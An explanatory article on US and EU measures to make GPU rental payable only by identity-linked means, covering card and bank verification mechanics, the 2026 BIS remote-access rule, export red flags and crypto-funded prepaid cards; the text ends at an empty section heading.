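# Restricting anonymous and cryptocurrency payment for GPU rental

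## How GPU rental is paid for, and why payment became a proposed control

GPU rental is the sale of time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running artificial intelligence models. Customers use the chips over the internet and never take delivery of them. The sellers, called compute providers, range from very large clouds to small hosts with a few dozen machines, and include neoclouds, which specialise in renting GPUs. Unlike a physical export of chips, a rental has no consignee or customs declaration. It leaves an account, a log of network connections and a payment. Of these, only the payment is likely to have passed through an institution legally required to know who the customer is.

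Since 2021 the US government has wanted cloud companies to record information about foreign customers, including their payment details. This recording has a basis in an executive order. Stricter measures would accept payment for GPU rental only from accounts with a verified holder, limit prepaid cards and cryptocurrency, and enlist companies such as Visa and Mastercard to enforce the limits. For GPU rental, these measures are mostly ideas carried over from other markets.

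### One rental, from sign-up to invoice

Suppose, as an ordinary case, that a four-person start-up wants to rent eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for a week. One of the four gives a compute provider an email address, a password and a card number. The provider's payment processor sends the card details to the acquirer, the institution that lets the provider accept cards and is responsible for checking the provider. The acquirer sends a request over the card network to the issuer, the institution that gave the customer the card and is responsible for checking the customer. The network's rules bind both the acquirer and the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the request within seconds. If it approves, the machines start, and at the end of the week or month the provider charges the card for the hours used and sends an invoice. The invoice shows the name that was typed at sign-up. The provider has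 learned that the card works, but it has not seen the issuer's file on the cardholder.

A larger order usually involves a sales team, a contract and a bank transfer, so the provider at least sees the name on the sending account. Smaller hosts often ask customers to buy prepaid credit, a balance with the provider from which usage charges are deducted. (A prepaid card is also loaded with money in advance, but the customer can use it at many merchants.) Some providers accept a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. On a decentralised GPU marketplace, a platform that matches renters with many independent GPU owners, the customer may pay in the marketplace's own token, and in some cases a smart contract releases the money to the owner.

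| Route | Who has verified the payer | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank card | The issuer | An approval, plus the name and billing address the customer typed |
| Prepaid card sold without an identity check | Nobody | Much the same approval |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | The name on the sending account |
| Prepaid credit | Whoever verified the payer for the top-up, if anyone | A balance |
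| Stablecoin from a hosted wallet (an exchange or other company holds it for the customer) | That company, where the law obliges it to | A sending address, often the company's own |
| Stablecoin from a self-hosted wallet (only the user holds the keys) | Nobody | A sending address |
| Marketplace token | Possibly the exchange that sold the token | A wallet address |

There appear to be no market-wide public figures on how GPU customers divide among these routes.

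Payment methods differ in how much they hide about the payer. A payment is anonymous when no party handling it holds the payer's verified identity and nothing links it to the payer's other payments. A prepaid card bought for cash with no identity check comes close. Most cryptocurrency is pseudonymous, because the public ledger shows every payment into and out of an address without naming its owner. An investigator who links one of those payments to a named account at an exchange may be able to attribute the rest. This is called blockchain tracing. A payment is identity-linked when a regulated institution has verified the holder of the account or card it comes from.

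The payment method does not determine what a compute provider knows about its customer. A provider can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business establishes and verifies who its customer is, and then accept stablecoins from a customer whose passport and company registration it has on file. It can also accept an ordinary bank card from someone it knows only by an email address. A KYC rule requires the provider to do its own checking, whereas a payment rule relies on a check that a bank has already done for purposes unrelated to GPUs.

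### From hackers' servers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, mount attacks from them and move on before investigators can obtain records. It was not about AI training. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign account holders. IaaS is rented processing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. Providers would have to record each account holder's name, address, national identification number, email address, telephone number, IP addresses and "means and source of payment", including the financial institution involved, card and account numbers, customer and transaction identifiers, and any "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier".

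The text has included wallet addresses from the start, but a duty to record a wallet address implies that customers may lawfully pay from one. The order requires evidence about payment without restricting how customers pay.

Payment evidence could help identify GPU renters, though nobody seems to have measured how well it does so. An investigator with a card number can ask the issuer who holds the card. A provider that sees one card or wallet funding ten accounts has reason to treat them as a single customer. This matters for any rule with a size threshold, because splitting an order across accounts is the obvious way to stay below it. Payment data can also contradict a sign-up form, as when a customer claims to be a Canadian university but pays from a company account in another country.

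The Commerce Department published its proposed cloud rule on 29 January 2024. It combined the earlier order's customer identification requirements with a request in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models on American infrastructure. US IaaS providers, whether they rent out GPUs or ordinary web servers, would have to run a "customer identification program" and ensure that their foreign resellers ran one too. Every customer would have to give enough information for the provider to tell foreign from domestic, but the duties to verify identity and keep records would apply to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. The proposal keeps the earlier order's payment list, including wallet addresses, with a catch-all for equivalent information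 from other payment methods.

The proposal's "special measures" would also let the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by customers in particular foreign jurisdictions. Because these measures depend on who the customer is or where they are, paying in stablecoins would not by itself trigger them.

At the end of 2026, the 2024 proposal appears to remain a nonbinding proposal, with no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. Commerce published no final version in the year after comments closed in April 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the presidential basis for the AI-training reports but not for the identity checks. The export-control rule of November 2026 did not finalize the proposal either, since it amends Parts 732 to 774 of the Commerce Department's regulations and the proposal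 belongs in Part 7.

Researchers had meanwhile made a separate case for KYC for computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) applied the banking model to the small number of customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They argued that controls on rented computing power can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit the quantity and cut off access at any time, which a seller cannot do once a chip is sold. Their scheme needs a threshold that is updated as the technology changes, record-keeping and reports on high-risk customers, a government office with the expertise to run it, and agreement with other countries. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) broadened the compute provider's role to four functions: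 securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators.

Both works are usual starting points for the idea of KYC for compute, and they focus on who customers are, how much compute they rent and what they use it for. Neither makes a ban on particular payment methods a main recommendation. Their argument could be extended to support one, since a provider that must know its large customers has an obvious interest in how they pay, but that is a further step and needs its own defence.

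### The 2026 remote-access rule

The rule that did take effect reaches customers through controls on hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the 2026 remote-access rule, which has applied since 19 November 2026. Earlier export controls barred Chinese-headquartered companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but nothing clearly stopped them from renting the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of top chip importers as data centres were built there to serve Chinese customers. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to close this route through third countries.

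The central provision requires a company to get an export licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips are destined for such a data centre. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

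Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's performance, is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). It therefore takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. National Law Review estimates that it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s. The start-up with eight H100s uses about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold.

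The unit measures capacity, not rental hours or dollars, so a payment record alone cannot show whether a customer is near the threshold. Working that out also requires the rental price and duration. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads, rather than counting each customer separately. On a natural reading, the access of a hundred small Chinese-owned customers at one site would be added together.

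The rule asks data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers. To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, which must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This is somewhat broader than the licence trigger, which depends on headquarters, because BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre declines or is unable to answer, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knew unless the seller resolves it. According to a separate National Law Review (2026) article, the control also covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already in place when a foreign data centre changes whom it serves.

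The rule's own summary of these duties does not mention payment. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise describes the "know your customer" component as a set of questions about who the customers are. The rule could still plausibly affect payment indirectly. A foreign data centre whose customers signed up with an email address and paid from self-hosted wallets would struggle to establish who owns them, and that would count against it under the red-flag provision. This is an inference from the text, and the pressure applies to unidentified customers however they pay. A data centre could respond by collecting ownership documents and still accept stablecoins. The pressure also falls mainly on large sites, because a host with 200 H100s and no linked facilities cannot reach the threshold whatever its customers conceal.

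Data centres that provided covered companies with a significant volume of computing power before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date (17 February 2027, by a simple count of days) or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would protect them from. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments and singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as topics for industry to comment on, so the numbers may still change.

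The rule in force requires ownership information from foreign data centres, but it leaves a large gap in the United States. As National Law Review observes, chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented from one. The 2024 proposed cloud rule would have covered those US rentals when the customer was foreign and required American providers to record payment data, but it has stalled.

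### What Congress has considered

BIS acted without the statute it had wanted. For years it had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate and license remote access and punish violations. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and that a bipartisan group of senators sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519. WilmerHale noted that it had not become law by 18 November, which leaves it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of its rule. Late in the year, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs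 on Nvidia, chip sales*, lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, but not the Remote Access Security Act. If that bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the milder Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An odd payment could presumably prompt such a report. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China also attaches KYC duties to individual export permissions. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

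### Restrictions in search of a proposer

There appears to be no published bill, rule or detailed policy paper that would make GPU rental payable only by identity-linked means. The nearest official text is the payment list in Executive Order 13984, which includes cryptocurrency only as a payment detail to be recorded. Limits on prepaid cards or direct cryptocurrency payment for GPU rental have no evident sponsor either. Some compute providers refuse certain payment methods in their terms of service, generally to limit fraud and unpaid bills, but these are commercial decisions that a provider can reverse when it wants the business.

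Duties on card networks are even further from being adopted. Every US instrument described above places its obligations on the compute provider, the chip seller or whoever holds the chips, and none gives Visa, Mastercard, an acquirer or an issuer a duty specific to GPU rental. The precedents come from other industries, such as online gambling, where US law since 2006 has required payment companies to block certain transactions.

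The argument for applying these measures to GPU rental is that they would spare hosts some of the work of verifying customers. Banks and card issuers already verify millions of people, so a small GPU host that would do a poor job of examining foreign passports could refuse money from unverified sources instead. The main difficulty is that, under the 2026 rule, BIS wants to know who ultimately owns and controls the customer, while a cleared payment shows only that a bank was willing to open an account for the payer.

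## What a card or bank payment proves about the customer

An approved payment shows that an account exists and can cover the charge. Further checks may also show that the payer had permission to use the account. A compute provider usually learns a verified name from a bank transfer but seldom from a card payment, so a rule requiring identity-linked payment would work quite differently for the two.

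### Inside a card authorisation

The start-up with eight H100s pays with a card belonging to one of its four members. She enters the card number, expiry date, security code, her name and a billing address. On many sites these details go straight to the payment processor, which keeps the card number and gives the provider a token (a substitute number that works only with that processor), along with the card's last four digits, brand and expiry date. The provider then usually has the processor request a small or zero-value authorisation to check whether the card is live.

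The request that reaches the issuer contains the card number, expiry date, security code, amount, currency and merchant details, including a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, scores the request for fraud, and sends back a code that means approval or gives a reason for refusal. Separate codes give the results of the security code and address checks. The issuer does not send back the cardholder's name, and an ordinary request does not ask it to check the name, so a payment can clear when the name on the form differs from the one in the issuer's file. Visa and Mastercard offer an optional name inquiry, in which the issuer compares a submitted name with its records and answers match, partial match or no match, but the provider has to request it and not every issuer supports it.

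The first six or eight digits of a card number identify the issuer, and a merchant can look them up in a table that lists the issuer's name, its country and the type of card (credit, debit or prepaid, and often consumer or business). A compute provider can compare that country with the one the customer gave at sign-up. A mismatch is weak evidence, since people keep cards from countries they have left and international companies often get all their staff cards from one bank. The listed issuer may also be a bank that issues cards for other firms, including cards funded from a cryptocurrency wallet. In that case the provider sees the name of the bank, not the firm that dealt with the cardholder.

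In address matching, the provider sends the billing address to the card issuer, which compares it with the one on file, usually checking only the numbers. For 410 Elm Street with the ZIP code 02139, it compares 410 and 02139. The issuer reports that both, one or neither of them match, or that the check is unavailable. It can approve the charge despite a mismatch and leave the provider to decide whether to accept it. Banks in the United States, Canada and the UK generally support the check, but many banks elsewhere do not. The check therefore works worst for foreign customers, whose identities the cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have required providers to verify.

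In 3-D Secure, the card issuer checks the person paying, and this check is harder to pass with details copied from a card. The provider's payment system sends the issuer the card number, the amount and information about the customer's browser or device. The issuer may accept these as familiar enough or challenge the customer, typically with a one-time code or a request to approve the payment in a banking app. The issuer then returns a status and a cryptographic value, which the provider attaches to the authorisation request. Merchants have a financial reason to use 3-D Secure, because the issuer normally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment that passed the check. Banks in the EU and the UK must apply strong authentication to most online card payments, with exemptions, while US law has no such general requirement.

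The authentication status contains no name. GPU providers also often bill after use, charging the stored card at the end of the month, when the customer is not there to authenticate the charge. The check therefore covers only the day she added the card.

By this point the start-up's provider knows which bank issued the card, that the numbers in the address match the bank's records, and that whoever added the card passed the bank's check. The card industry built these checks against stolen-card fraud, and they are good evidence of whether the real cardholder will dispute the charge, but poor evidence of who the customer is. The bank holds a verified name, but it is the employee's, and the bank may never have heard of the start-up.

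### Names on bank transfers

In a bank transfer, the payer's bank puts the payer's name and account number into the payment message. For cross-border transfers above a low threshold, international anti-money-laundering standards require the payer's bank to have verified this information. The provider's bank also receives the identifier of the payer's bank and often the payer's address. The provider's statement may show only a name and a reference, in which case the provider has to ask its bank for the rest.

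The sending bank's identifier and an international bank account number both include a country code for the bank or account, but the customer's headquarters may be in another country. For example, a payment from a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that banks there carries Singapore's country code. Some customers pay through a payment company that forwards the money from its own account, so the statement may show the payment company's name. The newer international message format has a field for the "ultimate debtor", the party on whose behalf the payer is paying, but that field depends largely on what the payer declares.

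The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee check the name of whoever is receiving a payment, so they give a GPU provider no information about the customer paying it. The customer enters the provider's name and account number, and the customer's bank asks the provider's bank whether the two belong together. The customer then sees a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check was not possible. UK banks began offering the service in 2020, and EU law has required it of euro-area banks since October 2025.

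A provider can run a name-matching check on a customer by treating the customer as someone it is about to pay. It asks which account the customer will use, sets up a small refund to that account, and reads the result. It must then confirm that later payments come from the same account. Alternatively, the customer can log in to its bank through a licensed intermediary that passes the account holder's name to the provider. This is an established practice in the UK and the EU. The United States has no name-matching service that every bank must join, though private firms sell checks of account ownership.

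All of these services confirm that a name matches an account number. Two unrelated companies in different countries can share a name, so a provider also needs something like a registration number to know which one it is dealing with.

### A same-name payment rule

No government appears to have published a rule of this kind for GPU rental. Brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges commonly accept deposits only from accounts in the customer's own name, and a version for compute providers would probably run as follows:

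1. The provider verifies the customer: for a company, its legal name, registration number and address, and the authority of the person placing the order.
2. The customer nominates a bank account or card in that name before the machines start.
3. The provider compares the names. It ignores differences such as "Ltd" and "Limited", and a member of staff looks at trading names and names transliterated from another script.
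4. If someone else pays, the provider holds the order until the customer has explained who the payer is. If the explanation fails, the money goes back to the account it came from.
5. The provider repeats the comparison whenever the customer adds or replaces a card or account, or changes its own name.

The first step matters most because a provider that skips it compares the name on the payment with a name the customer typed, so anyone can pass by typing the account holder's name.

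Cards fit the procedure badly. If the start-up is a registered company, its member's personal card fails the comparison, although small firms commonly pay this way. The provider could require a company card or a bank transfer, or it could accept the cards of directors and employees whose identity it has checked. The second option is looser, since the provider need only know who the payer is, but it is probably the one small customers could accept.

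An invented company, Alder Robotics Ltd of Leeds, orders 64 H100s for 30 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the bill is $115,200 (64 × 720 × 2.50). The provider finds the company in the UK register, confirms that the person ordering is a director, and asks which account will pay. A payee check on that account returns a match for Alder Robotics Limited. The money arrives from the same account under the same name, and the provider starts the machines. The payment is further evidence that the customer is the real company, because anyone can copy a company's details from a public register, but an impostor would have trouble paying from its bank account.

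Now suppose the customer is Lindner Imaging GmbH of Munich, also invented, and the transfer comes from Lindner Asia Pte Ltd in Singapore. Despite the shared name, these are separate legal entities, so the provider holds the order and asks why one is paying for the other. The customer replies that its Singapore subsidiary runs the group's cloud budget. It sends a chart of the group and a letter in which the subsidiary agrees to pay, and the provider checks the chart against the company registers in both countries.

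If the ultimate parent is a German family firm, the provider records the subsidiary as an approved payer and releases the machines. If the parent is headquartered in Shanghai and the machines are outside the United States, the order counts towards the 12,000,000 TPP threshold of the 2026 remote-access rule. Sixty-four H100s account for 1,013,248 TPP, or about 8 per cent of the threshold. A careful provider would have asked about the parent when it verified the customer, but the odd payment gave the provider a second chance to ask.

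If Lindner instead rents through a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, which pays from its own account in its own name and passes every check. Lindner appears nowhere in the provider's records. The provider would need the reseller's customer files to find Lindner, which is why the 2024 proposal extended its identification duty to foreign resellers.

### What the provider borrows from the bank

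Under a same-name rule, the GPU provider relies on the bank's verification of the account holder. For a company, this has usually included asking who owns at least 25 per cent of it, but the provider does not see the answer. Anti-money-laundering rules let one regulated firm rely on another's identity checks, but the relying firm must be able to obtain the underlying information and remains responsible for the result. A GPU provider has no such arrangement with the sending bank, so it cannot simply ask who owns the payer.

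The provider therefore still lacks the ownership information that the 2026 rule depends on. The rule also covers customers of any nationality that train or provide models for companies headquartered in restricted countries, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day likewise describes a licence requirement when renters use remote access to train or supply models that go to entities in those countries. A German firm doing this for a Chinese client would pay for its GPUs from its own account under its own name. Its bank might see the client's payments, but the GPU provider would not.

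A payment also doesn't show who logs in to the machines, because an account holder can share access with colleagues, contractors or strangers. Even a holder whom the bank has verified correctly may be acting for somebody else, as when an employee pays for the firm with a personal card or a front company pays for a hidden owner.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues rated how easily customers could falsify the data that compute providers hold. They drew on conversations, public information and the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Lambda. They concluded that customers could potentially falsify much of the identifying information: name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers and language. They rated the hardware a customer ordered and the hours it ran as highly difficult or impossible to alter.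 Power use and network traffic fell in between, because a customer could disguise a workload but would probably lose performance.

This rating is too coarse to show how useful a payment check is. It groups card data with browser language, which anyone can change in a few seconds. A false billing name is just as easy to enter, but only a real card can pass the issuer's challenge, so a customer who wants to hide must get access to one through somebody else. The rating is also a judgement, not a test result. Nobody seems to have published how often false card details get past GPU providers.

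An invoice seems to be good evidence of how much computing power an account used, even if the name on it is false. Egan and Heim point out that providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total computing operations.

For customers large enough to train the most advanced models, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company or its beneficial owners. They think this may be necessary when a well-resourced customer is trying to conceal its identity. The expense is plausible because such customers are few, but it would be far out of proportion for someone renting eight GPUs.

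### Payment red flags in export guidance

US export officials treat some ways of paying as suspicious, in guidance written mainly for sales of goods. The list of red flags that accompanies BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, includes a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally be sold on credit. The guidance now has some reach over data centres, because a company that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient to follow it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

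The sanctions on Russia led to more specific payment flags. In June 2022, BIS and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued a joint alert to banks with 22 red flags, by the count of the law firm Miller & Chevalier. They added a supplement in May 2023. That November they extended the approach to evasion worldwide in *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a joint notice to financial institutions, including credit card operators, that lists AI chips and GPUs among the goods to scrutinise. The table pairs the notice's main payment flags, and the older one about cash, with their nearest equivalents in GPU rental. These equivalents are inferences, since neither agency has written flags for rentals.

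| Official red flag for exports | Nearest equivalent in GPU rental (inferred) |
|---|---|
| A payment due from a country of concern arrives at the last minute through another country or company | A customer registers a Chinese bank account, then pays the first invoice from a company elsewhere |
| The payer is at a potential transshipment point, a place through which goods pass on their way to somewhere else | The payer is in a country where neither the customer nor the data centre operates |
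| The buyer pays far above the market price | A customer accepts rates well above those of comparable hosts |
| The buyer offers cash when the sale would normally involve financing | A new customer prepays a long contract that the provider normally bills monthly |

FinCEN and BIS warn that no single flag is necessarily a sign of wrongdoing, and most of these flags would often be false alarms in GPU rental. Hosts ask for prepayment, prices move with the supply of chips, and a customer in a hurry may overpay for innocent reasons. A change of payment route is a more useful flag, because the provider can see both the old payer and the new one, and the same-name procedure already requires a new comparison when the route changes.

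BIS later gave the change of route more weight, listing it in *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) among four red flags that indicate a high probability of evasion. The others are a customer's refusal to give details such as end users or ownership, a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list, and an address shared with a listed party or known for diversion. A bank that cannot resolve one of these red flags should refrain from further transactions with the parties. Otherwise it risks liability under General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to finance or service an item covered by US export rules while knowing of a violation. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the 2026 rule.

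BIS does not expect banks to check for these flags before a payment goes through, because banks will seldom have enough information. If a bank finds a flag afterwards, it counts towards what the bank knows about the next payment. BIS recommends real-time screening only against certain restricted-party lists, for cross-border payments and other transactions likely to involve exports. It does not expect banks to collect extra names for this screening.

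A bank working to this timetable might notice something only after the customer has finished using the rented GPUs. It could file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, but US law forbids it to tell the parties to the transaction, so the compute provider might never learn of it. A card issuer normally sees the merchant and the amount of a charge, but not the hardware rented. Renting chips located in the United States is not an export.

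BIS's guidance specific to AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 new red flags, none of which concerns how the customer pays. They include a buyer with little or no online presence, a parent company whose headquarters the seller cannot determine, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. Another is a company that rents out computing power and cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also advises sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and to visit data centres or use independent auditors.

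No revised list of payment flags appears to have followed. The 2026 rule's own red flag concerns missing customer information. Katten says the rule may affect companies that finance data centres outside the United States, so a lender may ask a GPU host who owns its customers before any bank asks how those customers pay.

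## Limiting prepaid, virtual and crypto-funded cards

A card payment helps identify a customer only if someone has verified the cardholder's identity. Issuers of some prepaid and crypto-funded cards leave that check to another company, which may do it badly or skip it. Several large cloud providers and neoclouds already refuse prepaid or virtual cards, though none cites export controls as the reason.

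### How a brand gets into the card network

A crypto-funded card usually depends on a licensed institution that belongs to the Visa or Mastercard network and controls a range of issuer numbers (a card's opening digits). The institution lets another company, the brand, offer cards in that range. The brand advertises the card, signs up customers, asks for whatever identity details it wants and accepts their cryptocurrency. Hamad (2026), in *Crypto payment cards and financial crime risks*, a report for the blockchain-tracing firm Crystal Intelligence, says that the licensed institution remains responsible for identity checks. The card networks do not sign up the brands directly, but oversee them mainly through that institution.

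The licensed institution used to be a bank, working with a separate company that ran the card programme. Tiger Research's *Still 1990* describes newer issuers, such as Rain and Reap, that do both jobs. The Economist reported in September 2026 that Visa and Mastercard have begun admitting start-ups with payments licences to networks once mostly reserved for banks. It counted about 100 identifiable crypto-card brands in April and 250 in September. Many of these depend on the same few suppliers, and Tiger Research found that most of the consumer brands were connected to Rain.

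When the cardholder buys something, the issuer sells enough of the cryptocurrency to cover the price and sends ordinary money through the card network. In the Mastercard explainer *What is a crypto card?*, Hyman (2026) says the merchant will not know that cryptocurrency funded the purchase. The cards also work with self-hosted wallets. If the start-up with eight H100s paid for its week this way, at the assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the compute provider would receive $3,360 (8 × 168 × 2.50) and an ordinary card approval.

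A card's format and funding source don't show whether anyone verified the holder's identity. A company can give its staff virtual cards that draw on a verified bank account, and a crypto-card brand may have checked a customer's passport. A rule against virtual or crypto-funded cards would block many identified people along with the unidentified ones.

### Legal caps on anonymous prepaid cards

US and EU law both allow some prepaid cards without an identity check, but only for small amounts. In the United States, FinCEN's 2011 prepaid access rule requires companies that run prepaid programmes to verify each cardholder's identity unless the card stays within certain limits. The EU's limits come from its anti-money-laundering directive. A regulation that applies directly in every member state will replace them on 10 July 2027.

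| | United States | EU until July 2027 | EU from 10 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most an unverified card may hold | $1,000 | €150 | €150, where the national supervisor grants an exemption |
| Limits on spending | $1,000 a day, with no transfers abroad or between users | €50 per online payment | Only purchases from the issuer or within a network of service providers |
| Topping up | Only from a bank or similar deposit-taking institution | Up to €150 a month, for use in one country | None |
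| Cards from outside the jurisdiction | No matching duty on acquirers | Acquirers may accept anonymous cards that meet equivalent conditions | Acquirers must refuse anonymous cards, unless technical standards allow an exception for proven low risk |

The American exemption seems to exclude reloadable crypto-funded cards, whatever their value, because a cryptocurrency wallet is not a deposit-taking institution. Banks that issue prepaid cards follow a separate identification rule. Under 2016 guidance from US regulators, a bank must generally identify the holder of a reloadable card but not of a simple gift card. Outside the two jurisdictions, the rules vary. According to Hamad, countries that permit light checks typically do so for accounts that transact less than $1,000.

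These amounts buy little computing power. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1,000 pays for 400 GPU-hours, or eight H100s for about two days. A €50 online payment pays for roughly 20. The 2027 change would matter most to a compute provider with an EU acquirer, because that acquirer would have to refuse anonymous cards from abroad. It would not bind the acquirer of an American host.

Enforcement also depends on how issuers classify their own cards. The tables that acquirers use to look up issuer numbers can mark prepaid programmes as anonymous, but the marker is based on the issuer's classification. If a programme's rules require identity checks but the brand neglects them, the table will probably not list its cards as anonymous.

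### What investigators found

Hamad's team searched websites, Telegram channels, cryptocurrency forums and app stores, and identified almost one hundred crypto-card providers. The researchers registered accounts and reviewed what the providers asked for. They found that 67.7 per cent offered what Hamad calls "low-friction" sign-up, meaning they either required no identity details or collected details without verifying them. The figure counts all providers equally, regardless of how many customers they have, and covers only sign-up. The Economist points out that some providers may demand identification once a cardholder begins to spend, and that some can verify a customer without asking for documents.

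The team also traced payments through about 120 wallets that it linked to the brands. These wallets received more than $1.18 billion between January 2024 and January 2026, according to the report's summary (the detailed results give $1.16 billion), and inflows grew by 66 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Hamad left out large exchanges that offer cards as a sideline, one of which received $2.04 billion by itself. The total measures cryptocurrency sent to the brands' wallets, including those of brands that verify their customers, so it is not an estimate of anonymous card spending.

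Hamad classified $161.7 million of the inflows as high-risk, including $153.6 million from gambling services. The remaining $8 million or so, which includes money linked to sanctioned parties, theft and scams, is about 0.7 per cent of all inflows. Tracing can miss bad sources, and Crystal Intelligence has a commercial interest in the gap it describes because it sells tracing tools. Still, the report is stronger evidence that weak checks are common than that criminals supply most of the money.

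To test one of these services, a reporter for The Economist applied for a Visa card through a Telegram channel that promised "no documents, no waiting and no long forms", and had it linked to Apple Pay within minutes. The brand did not clearly identify its issuer. It advertised a limit of $500,000 a month, but The Economist did not report spending anywhere near that much, so it is unknown whether the issuer would have honoured the limit.

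The magazine's evidence on AI purchases comes largely from a source at an American brand whose cards Rain issues. This person sees hundreds of people a month sign up with Chinese identity documents and addresses outside China. One user applied from an internet address in Shenzhen, then spent $50,000 on ChatGPT subscriptions through another country's app store. The source guessed that a substantial part of all stablecoin card spending goes toward access to American AI models for resale in China. The data provider Paymentscan put total stablecoin card spending at over $1.1 billion in August 2026. Tiger Research gives a different picture of demand. It found that one company handles more than half of all crypto-card transactions and draws much of its web traffic from Bangladesh, India, Egypt and Nigeria, where people have limited access to dollars. The source's guess and the web traffic data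 are both weak evidence of what cardholders buy.

Visa told The Economist that it follows the law everywhere and prohibits illegal activity on its network. Mastercard said it takes governance seriously and bans reloadable cards issued without KYC checks. Rain, Reap and Wirex, among the largest issuers, said they take compliance seriously. Rain accepts Chinese identity documents, because their holders may live abroad, but rejects applicants who give a Chinese address. The Economist found that several brands using Rain let rejected applicants apply again. Rain said it was investigating the reports, and that it maintains high standards and abides by all regulations.

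Neither investigation reports anyone renting GPUs with a crypto-funded card. The Economist's evidence concerns access to AI models, as does Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used Claude accounts partly paid for with virtual cards. Extending this evidence to GPU rental is an inference from how the cards work, since a card that clears at an app store can also clear at a compute provider. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50,000 would rent 64 H100s for 13 days. A card that really allowed $500,000 a month could rent about 277 H100s for 30 days. Together, those GPUs would reach roughly 37 per cent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the 2026 remote-access rule.

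This is probably less common in GPU rental. Subscriptions are small, standard purchases that a reseller can make in bulk, while a customer who wants hundreds of GPUs usually has to talk to a sales team. Model companies have also been more willing to accept prepaid cards, which many clouds reject. In November 2025, Anthropic's *What payment methods can I use?* listed prepaid cards as an accepted payment method for Claude.

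### Which clouds and neoclouds refuse them

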